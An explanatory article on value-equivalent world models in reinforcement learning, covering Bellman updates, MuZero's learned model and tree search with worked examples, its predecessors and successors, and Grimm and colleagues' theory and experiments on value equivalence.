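# Value-equivalent world models: planning with models that predict only rewards and values

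## Planning with a learned model: the terms and the question

A value-equivalent world model is a learned model that an artificial agent uses to plan its actions. It has to predict correctly how much reward an action will bring and how good the resulting situation is, but it can leave out everything else about the future, such as the next screen of a video game or the next frame from a robot's camera. MuZero, the game-playing system that DeepMind published in 2020, is the best-known agent that plans with a model trained on this general principle. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory. It defines two models as value equivalent if, for chosen policies and functions, they produce the same updates to an agent's estimates of value.

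### States, rewards and values

These ideas belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as an image, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The state is a description of the situation complete enough that knowing the past would not improve a forecast of what comes next. A chess player can see nearly all of the state on the board, but a robot with one camera sees only part of it and has to infer the rest from earlier frames.

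A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the sum of rewards the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, so a two-step delay multiplies it by γ². If γ is 0, only the next reward counts.

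Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), illustrates these terms with a corridor of five squares. The game stops at either end square, one of which is the goal. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. We call the three squares in between A, B and C, with C next to the goal, and use the policy "always step towards the goal" with γ = 0.9.

The Bellman operator works out the values of such a policy from any starting guess. It replaces the guess for each state with the expected immediate reward plus the discounted guess for the state that follows:

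new v(s) = expected value of [ r + γ · v(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, r the reward for the action the policy picks, and s′ the next state. Starting from zero everywhere, repeated updates give these numbers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one update | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After two | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After three | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

A fourth update changes nothing, because these are the true values. Grimm and colleagues note that repeating the update from any starting guess converges on the value of the policy, though in larger problems it usually gets there only in the limit. A different policy gives a different operator. If the agent at C tosses a coin to choose its direction, one more update from the last row puts C at 0.905, the average of 1 (for stepping into the goal) and 0.81 (for stepping back to B, whose value of 0.9 is discounted once).

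The update to B used only the reward for the step and the value of the square the step leads to. Painting the squares or hanging pictures on the walls would not change any number in the table.

### Habit and planning

In model-free learning, an agent can learn good values without predicting which state comes next. After each action, it observes the reward and the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state slightly towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the new state. If it keeps an estimate for each action in each state, it can choose what to do by looking up the action with the highest estimate. This resembles habit, as when a commuter slows at the same bend every morning without picturing what would happen otherwise.

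Model-based learning adds a model, a learned function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. With a model, the agent can apply Bellman updates or look several moves ahead without acting in the environment. A sequence of these imagined steps is called a rollout. Some agents use rollouts in the background as extra training for their policy. Others, including MuZero, search through imagined futures when they choose an action. The usual reason to learn a model is to reduce the number of interactions with the environment. Murphy points out that model-free methods may need many interactions before they find a good policy, which is a problem when each one is expensive or slow.

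A small experiment shows both the benefit and the risk of planning with a learned model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, put several learners in a maze of six rows by nine columns, with a reward only at the goal and a wall with a single gap. One learner was model-free. Another used the same update rule but, after each real step, made fifty more updates on transitions recalled from a simple learned model. Over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over thirty runs, the learner with the model reached the goal 42 times and the model-free learner about 3 times. Rawat then moved the gap to the other end of the wall without telling the learners. Over the next 2,000 steps, the learner with the model reached the goal only about 10 more times, because its model still contained the old gap, and the model-free learner reached it fewer than one more time. At least in this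 maze, having an outdated model was no worse than having none, but most of the advantage was lost.

A model also depends on its training data. The policy that collected the data, called the behaviour policy, determines which states and actions the data cover, and the model is not guaranteed to predict well for an action that the behaviour policy never took.

A world model is a model that an agent uses to simulate the consequences of actions before taking them. Researchers disagree about how closely it must resemble the world to be useful for planning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says that a world model is not a perfect simulator and judges its worth by whether it captures what matters "for prediction and control". But the details that matter for control may be a small part of those that matter for prediction.

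### What a model can be trained to predict

Before pulling out to pass a bus on a wet road, a driver predicts how fast her car will gather speed, whether the next lane will stay clear, and how long the car would take to brake if it didn't. Her model covers brakes, grip and lanes, and it is no worse for overtaking because it leaves out the colour of the houses along the road.

Engineers building a comparable model for a machine must choose a training target, the quantity the model is trained to predict. They have three main options, all of which usually start from a hidden state, the vector of numbers that represents a situation inside the agent's network.

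One option is to predict the next observation. The model steps its hidden state forward, and a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into observations, produces the expected image. Training penalises differences between that image and the real one. When the decoder is reproducing an observation from its own hidden state, this penalty is called reconstruction loss. A driver doing the same would picture the whole view through the windscreen a second from now, including the houses. The Dreamer agents work this way, and Murphy credits one of them, DreamerV3, as the first method to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. The drawback is that effort goes into predicting whatever fills the image, whether or not it matters to the task.

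Engineers can instead train the model to predict the next hidden state. An encoder, the network that turns observations into hidden states, processes the real next observation, and a state-prediction loss penalises the gap between that encoding and the predicted hidden state. In the driving example, the driver keeps a summary (speed, gap, lane) and predicts what it will be when she next looks up, without having to predict what the houses will look like. However, if the encoder turns every observation into the same vector, the next vector is perfectly predictable but useless. Designers therefore combine this target with others, such as reward, or take technical precautions against this collapse.

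The minimal option is to predict only reward and value. MuZero is trained this way, except that its model also predicts promising actions. Its training never compares an imagined hidden state with the real next observation or with that observation's encoding. Similarly, the driver's imagined scene could be arbitrarily odd, as long as it led her to judge correctly how well each manoeuvre would turn out. Value equivalence is a property of the trained model, and training on these targets does not guarantee it.

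Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bridging State and History Representations* that an encoding good enough to predict rewards and observations is also good enough to predict rewards and the next hidden state. They also proved that an encoding good enough to predict rewards and the next hidden state contains everything that the best achievable values depend on. The reverse need not be true in either case, so of the three targets, predicting values requires the least of an encoding. The theorem covers only encodings that meet their target exactly, so it does not show which target a real network learns best from. Real systems also sometimes combine targets. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, adds a state-prediction loss to MuZero's targets. Ni and colleagues list the type of encoding that MuZero itself learns as "unknown".

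### The Popperian creature

Philosophers described planning in an inner world long before these systems existed. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, sorts creatures by how they find good behaviour. Darwinian creatures have their behaviour fixed at birth, and natural selection removes the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try actions in the world and repeat those that are rewarded, which works as long as an early mistake does not kill them. Popperian creatures test actions internally first. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that such a design "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees*, likewise says that a Popperian creature need not perform the options it is testing. Dennett argues that this testing requires an inner environment containing a good deal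 of information about the outer one, since otherwise the actions it favours would succeed no more often than guesses. He also warns that the inner environment need not be a replica, just as a little stove in the head does not have to burn a little finger. In *Kinds of Minds*, he adds that pilots who learned from a book what might go wrong in the air would be as Popperian as pilots who practised in a flight simulator, though perhaps less well prepared.

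### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about whether getting values right is enough for planning. Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent should use its limited capacity for what planning needs, and that modelling every transition between states is often difficult and unnecessary. Some recent evidence supports this view. *VPFlow* (2026) tested agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, and found that models with lower error in predicting their next hidden state planned worse than models trained to predict value. However, the comparison put state prediction at a disadvantage, because the architecture included none of the usual precautions against collapse.

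The opposing worry is that values always depend on a particular reward and policy. If the driver is asked to find the house with the blue door, she needs a detail that her model could safely omit before. Animals seem to prepare for such changes. Dennett recalls experiments of the 1930s and 1940s in which rats explored a maze that held no food. When the experimenters later put something the rats wanted in the maze, those rats found it much faster than newcomers did. A model trained to predict only reward and value would not need to learn the layout of the empty maze, because both are zero everywhere and it could predict them perfectly by always outputting zero. How much this matters for agents in practice is an empirical question, and it depends on how much the new task differs from the old one.

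A second disagreement is about whether such a model is an inner world at all. A model of rewards and values can qualify if the test is whether the agent rejects bad actions before taking them. Dennett's book for pilots suggests that the information may come in almost any form. But his book explains what may happen in the air, whereas a model of rewards and values might amount to a list of manoeuvres, each with a mark out of ten. Such a list could save a pilot's life, but it is less clear that a pilot who consults it is testing a hypothesis about the world, because an entry can be wrong only about the mark.

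The remaining dispute matters most to people who have to inspect the agent. Suppose a self-driving car plans with a learned model and declines to overtake a bus. If the model predicts observations, an engineer can decode the imagined future and look for a cyclist in the next lane. If it predicts only reward and value, the engineer has a vector of numbers and a low score. The vector may encode the cyclist in a form that takes further work to extract, or it may encode only that overtaking here tends to end badly. The car would stay behind the bus in either case, so the engineer cannot tell which is true from its behaviour on this road.

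## How MuZero plans without predicting what it will see

MuZero builds on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). AlphaZero plans by trying moves in a simulator that contains the rules of the game. The simulator supplies the position after each move, the legal moves and the result when the game ends. Outside board games, programmers can rarely write such a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which keeps AlphaZero's search but replaces the simulator with a learned model.

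### Three functions and a rollout

The model consists of three neural networks, and training adjusts all of them together. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state:

s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state:

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

The prediction function f reads two things from a hidden state, a policy p and a value v:

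pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The superscript k counts imagined steps, and the subscript t counts real ones.

Suppose the agent is playing Ms. Pac-Man, one of the 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark, and has reached a junction. The function h encodes the last 32 frames and actions as a hidden state, s⁰. To try out "left, then up", the program gives s⁰ and "left" to g, which returns a reward (10 points, say, for a pellet) and a new hidden state, s¹. It then gives s¹ and "up" to g, which returns a second reward and s². For each hidden state, f outputs a value and a first guess at good actions. A rollout of K steps applies g K times. The program uses real frames only to compute s⁰, and it never generates a picture of the maze or the ghosts.

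In Atari, h compresses heavily. Thirty-two colour frames of 96 by 96 pixels contain nearly 885,000 numbers, and the hidden state has about 9,200. In Go, h expands its input. The board has 361 points and the hidden state has 92,416 numbers, which is ample room for the whole position. The design doesn't require the hidden state to either keep the board or leave it out. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". David Silver, who led the team, told Fortune (2020) that the instruction to the system was to "make up your own internal fiction about how the world works", which was acceptable as long as the fiction's results matched reality when the agent used it.

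### Where the training targets come from

Training draws on games that the agent has already played and stored. The program picks a moment t in a stored game, encodes the observations up to that moment with h, and then feeds g the actions that the agent really took next. In all the published experiments K was 5, so the model had to predict five steps ahead without seeing any of the frames in between. The program compares its predictions with the record:

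| Prediction at step k | Target | Where the target comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rᵏ | uₜ₊ₖ | The reward that the environment really gave at that step |
| Policy pᵏ | πₜ₊ₖ | The share of visits each action received in the search that the agent ran at that moment |
| Value vᵏ | zₜ₊ₖ | The rewards that followed in the stored game, plus the value from a later search |

The loss adds up the errors. In the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, it has this form:

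loss = Σₖ₌₀ᴷ policy error(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀ᴷ value error(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁ᴷ reward error(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

The reward sum starts at 1 because no imagined action comes before step 0. The last term discourages large network weights θ and is unrelated to the environment.

The value target needs the most explanation. In board games it is simply the final result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Atari games can last half an hour, so there the program adds up only the next n rewards and then uses the search's own estimate for everything after them:

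zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

Here ν is the value the search assigned to the position n steps later. MuZero used n = 10 and a discount γ of 0.997. As a simpler example, with n = 2 and γ = 0.9, rewards of 0 and 10 followed by a search value of 50 give a target of 0 + 9 + 40.5 = 49.5.

No term in the loss refers to the next observation or its encoding, although the stored game contains the frames from t + 1 to t + 5. Those frames still influence training indirectly. If a ghost comes round the corner at t + 3, the agent's search at that step starts from a frame that shows the ghost. The ghost may have lowered the search's value and shifted its visits to other actions, and both are targets for the model. Training therefore pushes the model to anticipate the ghost to the extent that the ghost changes the score or the choice of action. In Go, chess and shogi, the designers dropped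 the reward term because no points arrive before the end, so only the game's result and the search's visit counts shape the hidden states.

Grimm and colleagues later proved a connection between this loss and value equivalence. Their proof does not establish how well the model predicts the results of unfamiliar behaviour.

### The tree search

With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 sequences of five steps. Monte Carlo tree search avoids scoring them all by exploring some imagined futures more than others. It builds a tree in which each node is a hidden state and each branch is an action. For every branch, the program stores the number of visits N, the average value Q over those visits, and the policy prior P, which is the probability that f assigned to the action.

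The search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the present situation and follows the branch with the highest score, node after node, until it comes to a branch with nothing beyond it. It then calls g and f once each to create a new node there and passes the result back up the tree. The score of an action is

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

where the total counts visits to all the actions at that node. The first part favours actions that have turned out well. The second part is a bonus for actions that the prior recommends and the search has not yet tried much. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows so slowly that after 800 visits it is still only about 1.29. Because game scores vary enormously in size, the search also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree so far.

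Suppose that two actions at a node have these figures, for a total of 14 visits:

| Action | Prior | Value | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.25 × 0.7 × 3.74 / 11 ≈ 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 × 0.3 × 3.74 / 5 ≈ 0.28 | 0.78 |

The search chooses right. The network's prior for left was more than twice its prior for right, but the ten visits to left have shrunk left's bonus, and right's higher value now gives it the higher score. The prior still strongly affects which actions the search tries. An untried action with a prior of 0.3 would have a bonus of about 1.4 at this node, and the search would try it next. With a prior of 0.01, its bonus would be below 0.05, and the search might never try it.

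Suppose the next simulation takes the action "right" and then a second action that creates a new node. The function g predicts a reward of 0 for the first step and 0.2 for the second, and f gives the new node a value of 0.6. Without discounting, the simulation's return for "right" is 0 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The search averages this into the earlier result, which gives (4 × 0.5 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.56, and raises the visit count to 5. With a discount, the search would multiply the leaf's value by γ for each step back up the tree. The sum has the same form as a Bellman update, but the model predicts every reward and value in it.

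After the last simulation, the agent uses the visit counts at the root to choose an action. During training on Atari, it sampled actions in proportion to N^(1/T), where N is an action's visit count and the temperature T fell from 1 to 0.25 as training went on. With two actions visited 10 and 4 times, it would choose the more visited one 71% of the time at first and 98% of the time at the end. The visit counts also become the policy target for later training. Because the search usually improves on the network's initial policy, training on these targets gives later searches a better prior.

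MuZero's search can reach situations that never occur in a real game. AlphaZero's simulator ruled out illegal moves everywhere in the tree and stopped the search when a game ended. MuZero receives the list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, it relies on the network giving almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its training games, and the search can continue past checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues handled this by training the network to keep predicting the same value after a game ends. Allowing play after checkmate misrepresents chess, but it doesn't harm the choice of move as long as the values are right.

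### The systems that led to MuZero

Four earlier systems had planned with models that did not have to match the environment. In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) built the planning calculation, value iteration, into the network. Value iteration repeats Bellman updates that always assume the best action. On a grid map, the update for each square needs only the neighbouring squares, so a standard image-processing layer can carry it out. The network learned its own rewards and transitions for the map, which did not have to be the true ones as long as the resulting plan was useful. After training on some maps with obstacles, it found its way on new maps better than networks without a planning step. But the method had to cover every state at once, which restricted it to small, map-like problems.

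*The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2016) described a completely abstract model. It rolled a hidden state forward through imagined steps that did not have to match real ones, so a single step could jump to the end of a corridor. The only requirement was that the rewards and values along the way added up to the right total. The MuZero team credits the Predictron with introducing value-equivalent models, but it differed from MuZero in two ways. It had no actions, so it could forecast how things would go but could not choose between options. Its designers also trained it to predict many values at once, because they wanted a model that would serve more than one task. In a simulated game of pool, it predicted 280 values, covering events such as a ball hitting a cushion or dropping into a particular pocket. Predicting all of these requires a model to retain much more about the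 table than predicting a single score would.

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017) added actions in *Value Prediction Network*. Each imagined step in their model corresponds to an action the agent could take, and the model predicts the resulting reward and value. They also built a comparison model that was as similar as possible but predicted the next observation, and tested both in a small maze where the agent had 20 steps to collect as many goals as it could. When the maze was predictable and both models planned five steps ahead, the value model scored 9.29 and the observation model 9.30. When the goals moved at random, the value model scored 8.11 and the observation model 7.55, which was worse than always heading for the nearest goal (7.58).

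Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to averaging. If a goal may move left or right, a model that must predict a single picture produces a blur of the two outcomes, and the value of the blurred picture is not the average of the values of the two sharp ones. The value model can learn to predict that average directly. This is good evidence against observation models that predict a single future, but the experiment did not include models that can represent several. On Atari, the value model beat a standard model-free agent in seven of nine games.

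In that system the tree search chose actions and helped to set the training targets, but the network did not learn through the tree. Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, made the whole tree part of the network, so that training could adjust the model according to how the tree used it. To tie the model more closely to the environment, they also tried adding a penalty for wrong rewards, which improved performance, and a state-prediction loss, which did not, although some of MuZero's successors later benefited from one. They had hoped that such penalties would also make the agent's plans interpretable, but concluded that doing this reliably without losing performance was still an open problem.

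MuZero is closest to the value prediction network. MuZero's main addition was the policy prediction, which guides which moves the search tries first. The earlier system searched the four best options at each of the first three steps and only one at each step after that. With the policy prediction to guide it, MuZero could run hundreds of simulations per move and focus them on promising lines of play.

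### What MuZero achieved in 2019 and 2020

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and did slightly better in Go, although it was not given the rules. Both programs used 800 simulations per move, but MuZero's networks were smaller, with 16 blocks of layers compared with AlphaZero's 20. MuZero still relied on some knowledge of the games, since the environment supplied the legal moves for the current position and the designers chose by hand how to encode boards and moves.

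With 50 simulations per decision, MuZero reached a median score of 2,041% across 57 Atari games, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which was model-free, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A variant that learned more from each game by searching old games again with its newest network reached a median of 731% with only 200 million frames of play. The best earlier result with that much data was 431%.

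MuZero failed completely at some games, which the averages don't show. It scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the human tester scored 4,753, and close to 0 in *Venture*. Players of *Montezuma's Revenge* have to do a lot before they score any points. An agent that never scores has no rewards to learn from, like a value-only model in the rats' empty maze. But the training targets cannot fully explain the failure, because R2D2 also learned only from rewards and scored 2,061.

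The experiments on thinking time test the quality of the model most directly. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the trained programs more time per move than the 0.1 seconds they had used in training. MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator, up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times the search it was trained with, even though one might expect a learned model's errors to build up in larger searches. In *MuZero*, the announcement of the journal paper, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) reported that increasing the time from 0.1 to 50 seconds per move added more than 1,000 points of Elo, the rating scale used in chess and Go. They compared this to the difference between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

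In Atari, extra search helped much less. Scores rose slightly up to about 100 simulations and then levelled off, and MuZero played well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without search. The team suggests that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy network had learned most of what search could add.

Search still mattered while the agent was learning. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents that used more simulations per move during training improved faster and reached higher scores. Six simulations were enough to learn an effective policy, even though the game has eight possible actions. When the team removed the search and trained the same network with a standard model-free method, it learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. So in Atari the model helped mainly by improving the policy during training,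 while looking ahead when choosing a move made a large difference only in Go.

### MuZero's descendants in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind and others soon extended the method. The *'MuZero' directory*, an online bibliography, lists versions from 2021 for learning from recorded data and for large or continuous sets of actions, and versions from 2022 for environments with chance events. The original model could not represent chance events because g always gives the same output for the same input.

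The best-known practical use is video compression. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) describes a version that decides how strongly to compress each frame of a YouTube video. Its reward is a win or a loss against its own past performance, which combines requirements such as picture quality and a file size limit into one signal. DeepMind reported that it cut the amount of data by 4% on average on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. In offline tests the saving was 6.28% at equal quality, and Rawat warns against confusing the two figures. One of the researchers told Fortune (2022) that the system was running on most YouTube videos, a broader claim than DeepMind's own. An undated page on the company's site, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, still describes this use in the present tense. According to Rawat, the trained compressor skips the tree search for speed and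 takes the setting that its policy network rates most probable, so in this product, too, the model contributes during training.

Researchers continue to build on the design. *TransZero* (2025) uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, to expand many parts of the search tree in parallel. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) trains a single model for many tasks and still selects branches with MuZero's formula. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) applies the method to exact optimisation, where a solver repeatedly splits a hard problem into smaller ones and the agent decides which variable to split on. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) starts from EfficientZero V2, a MuZero successor with an added state-prediction loss, and gives it a model that represents a scene as separate objects.

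Search with learned models has nevertheless not become the usual way to build an agent. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that most work in the field is still model-free. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) offer one reason, which is that search can fail even when the model is accurate. In their example, each state in a chain has ten actions, of which one leads onward and nine lead to a dead end. A search that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if it looks three steps ahead, but only about one chance in ten million if it looks ten steps ahead, even with a perfect model. They also added search to a strong robot-control agent that had been working without it. The agent performed worse, although its model was about as accurate as that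 of a rival agent that gains from search.

They identify overestimation as the cause. The search chose actions that had rarely appeared in the value function's training, and some of these looked good only because their values were wrong. When Chang and colleagues trained several value functions and used the lowest estimate, search began to help, and the resulting agent did better than leading model-free and model-based agents across more than 50 tasks. MuZero's design avoids some of these difficulties. Its policy prior keeps the search from being random, and its value targets come from games in which the agent acted on its searches, so the values and the behaviour should match more closely. But the same reasoning applies to any agent that picks the highest of many estimates, and search with a value-equivalent model relies entirely on estimates.

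DeepMind's DiscoRL project, published in *Nature* in December 2025, used an automated process to discover a learning rule. According to notes on *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule outperformed earlier hand-designed rules on Atari and also worked on games not used during discovery. DeepMind's project page lists Junhyuk Oh, Gregory Farquhar and David Silver among the authors. They led the papers on the value prediction network, TreeQN and the Predictron, respectively.

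## The case that a model need only get values right

MuZero plays well with a model that does not predict frames, but its scores do not show when such a model is good enough for planning. Grimm and colleagues, including David Silver of the MuZero team, proposed an answer in 2020.

The argument is that a network has limited capacity, and a model trained to predict every transition uses some of it on details that never affect a decision. A planner that works with values uses its model only to compute Bellman updates. If two models always give the same updates, the planner will choose the same actions with either, so the designer can use whichever is easier to learn. This does not imply that a planner would do badly with a full model if the network had the capacity for one.

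### The definition

Value equivalence is relative to a set Π of policies that the agent might evaluate and a set V of functions that each assign a number to every state. Some of these functions are the true values of a policy, and others are rough guesses the agent makes while planning. In the five-square corridor, for example, the starting guess of zeros and each row of improved guesses were all such functions.

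A model is value equivalent to the environment, for Π and V, if

T̃_π v = T_π v  for every policy π in Π and every function v in V

Here T_π is the Bellman operator of policy π, computed with the environment's rewards and transitions, and T̃_π is the same operator computed with the model's. In each state, the model must give the correct total for the expected reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states. It can be quite wrong about which states come next, as long as this total is correct.

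### How the set of admissible models shrinks

Each pair of a policy and a function adds one equation per state that a model must satisfy, so enlarging the set of policies or the set of functions can only rule models out. The true model satisfies every equation. Grimm and colleagues proved that it is the only model that does so once the sets contain all policies and all functions. If the designer's network is too small to represent the true model, no model it can represent satisfies all of these equations.

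A function that is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else shows why. Its average over the next states is the probability of landing in that state. If the model has the right rewards and gives the right update for this function under a policy that always takes action a, it has the right probability of moving to that state after a. Repeating the check for every state and action recovers all the transition probabilities.

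The designer needs only finitely many checks for this. When the rewards are right, a model that matches two functions also matches every weighted sum of them, so it is enough to check as many functions as there are states, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. Similarly, it is enough to check one policy per action.

Grimm and colleagues also worked out how fast the set shrinks. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions, and suppose that the rewards are known. Take m policies, none of which can result from mixing the others state by state, and k functions, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. The dimension of the set of value-equivalent models, meaning the number of quantities still free to vary, satisfies

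dimension ≤ |S| (|S||A| − mk)

With 4 states, 2 actions, 2 policies and 2 functions, the bound is 4 × (4 × 2 − 2 × 2) = 16. Without any conditions, the dimension is 24, because each of the eight pairs of a state and an action has four probabilities that sum to 1, which leaves three of them free. The bound changes as follows for other numbers of policies and functions:

| Functions matched | Bound with one policy | Bound with two policies |
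|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 24 |
| 2 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

Policies and functions multiply each other's effect. With two policies, each new function removes eight dimensions from the set of possible models, and four functions leave only the true model. With one policy, even four functions leave many possible models. For instance, a policy that always takes the first action does not constrain what the model predicts for the second.

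The bound is loose. It gives 28 in the table, although there were only 24 dimensions to begin with. Its derivation leaves out the rule that probabilities sum to 1. With that rule included, two policies and two functions leave at most 8 dimensions, unless some weighted sum of the two functions is the same in every state, in which case exactly 16 can remain.

### Replacing a coin toss with its average

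Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a bad state, worth 0, or a good state, worth 1. The model instead sends the agent to a middling state, worth 0.5, every time. To keep the numbers simple, the step earns no reward and there is no discount. The table shows the updates for the value function v and for its square:

| | Update for v | Update for v² |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 |
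| Model | 0.5 | 0.5² = 0.25 |

For this action, the model is value equivalent if V contains only v, but not if V also contains v², because the model gets the average right but not the spread. An agent that maximises expected reward doesn't need the spread, so it can plan just as well with a model that leaves out the coin toss. An agent that wanted to avoid gambles would need the model to be right about v² as well.

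The example works only if some state is worth exactly 0.5. A network that learns its own hidden states can create such a state even if the environment has none. In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved that a deterministic model, which always predicts the same next state for the same input, can be enough for correct one-step updates in an environment with chance events. They see this as justifying the deterministic models that most researchers use, including MuZero's, but they also found that models with built-in randomness sometimes performed better.

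### Why the usual training target can mislead

The usual way to fit a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2023) contrasts such "task-agnostic" methods with newer ones that aim for accuracy only where decisions require it. If the network can represent the environment exactly, maximum likelihood will find the true model given enough varied data. A network too small for that will make some errors, and maximum likelihood does not weight them by their effect on value. Grimm and colleagues proved that it can miss a value-equivalent model even when the network could have represented one.

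They also constructed a case in which aiming for a value-equivalent model helps even though none is available. The environment has three states. Entering state 1 always earns a reward of 1, and from states 2 and 3 the agent always returns to state 1 on the next step. The agent's choice matters only in state 1, where the better of actions a and b is the one more likely to keep it there. The model is limited to one adjustable number for each action, the probability of moving to state 2, and it splits the remaining probability equally between states 1 and 3.

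| Chances from state 1 | a: stay | a: to 2 | a: to 3 | b: stay | b: to 2 | b: to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Value-based fit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Maximum likelihood gets the chance of moving to state 2 exactly right for both actions, so it estimates the chance of staying as 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b. An agent that plans with this model picks b, the worse action. The value-based fit uses a single function, equal to 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere, so it brings the chance of staying as close to the truth as the crude form allows. It estimates 0.5 for a, and the agent picks a. With a discount of 0.9, always taking a is worth 7.06 from state 1, compared with 6.10 for always taking b.

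The model that is better for planning makes less realistic predictions about where action a leads. It never predicts state 2, which a reaches 40% of the time, and it predicts state 3 half the time, though a never leads there. Neither error matters, because states 2 and 3 have the same value.

### Experiments with small models

To test whether the advantage appears outside constructed cases, Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three standard environments. In "four rooms", an agent walks through a building of 68 squares towards a corner that gives a reward, and one move in ten goes astray. In "catch", it slides a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In "cart-pole", it pushes a cart to keep a pole balanced. In each, the team collected a million transitions from a random policy, fitted models by both methods, planned with each model, and measured how well the resulting policy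 performed in the real environment.

The experiments also limited the models' capacity. In four rooms and catch, a model of rank k had to form its forecast for each state by mixing the same k forecasts in different proportions. In cart-pole, both kinds of model were neural networks with a similar restriction on their layers. The comparison model learned to predict the next state.

The value-equivalent models led to better policies in all three environments, and the gap was widest when the models had the least capacity, as the argument from scarcity predicts. But some of the comparisons gave the value-equivalent models privileged information. In one set of experiments, V consisted of the true values of randomly generated policies, which the team computed from the exact rules of the environment. An agent that knew those rules would not need to learn a model. The other set is fairer because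 V contained only functions the agent could represent, such as functions that give the same number to every state in a group. The value-equivalent models still mostly did better, sometimes by a wide margin. However, the environments are tiny compared with Atari games, and all the data came from random behaviour.

### Which functions should count

In practice, the designer has to choose a V large enough for the model to plan reliably but small enough that it doesn't have to represent everything. Grimm and colleagues offered two ways to narrow the choice.

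A planner starts from a guess at the value function and updates it repeatedly, so the only functions that matter are the ones it produces along the way. In the three-state example, every update gives states 2 and 3 the same value, whatever the initial guess or policy. After the first update, a model therefore never has to tell those two states apart.

The other argument is based on the agent's limits. Suppose the agent can represent only value functions that assign one number to each group of similar states. Then a model with the right probabilities of moving between groups is as good as any other, because the agent cannot use finer detail.

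Amir-massoud Farahmand had already studied the problem with colleagues, including Barreto, under the name of value-aware model learning. As Rawat sets it out, their 2017 method scores a model by its worst case:

loss = the largest value, over all v in V, of ‖ average of v(s′) in the model − average of v(s′) in the environment ‖

The double bars stand for the typical size of the difference over the states and actions in the data. In the coin-toss example, the loss is 0 if V contains only v, and 0.25 if V also contains v². Guarding against the worst case is safe, but it can use model capacity on functions that the planner never needs. In 2018 Farahmand therefore proposed an iterative version that replaces the worst case with the agent's current value estimate and refits the model as the estimate improves.

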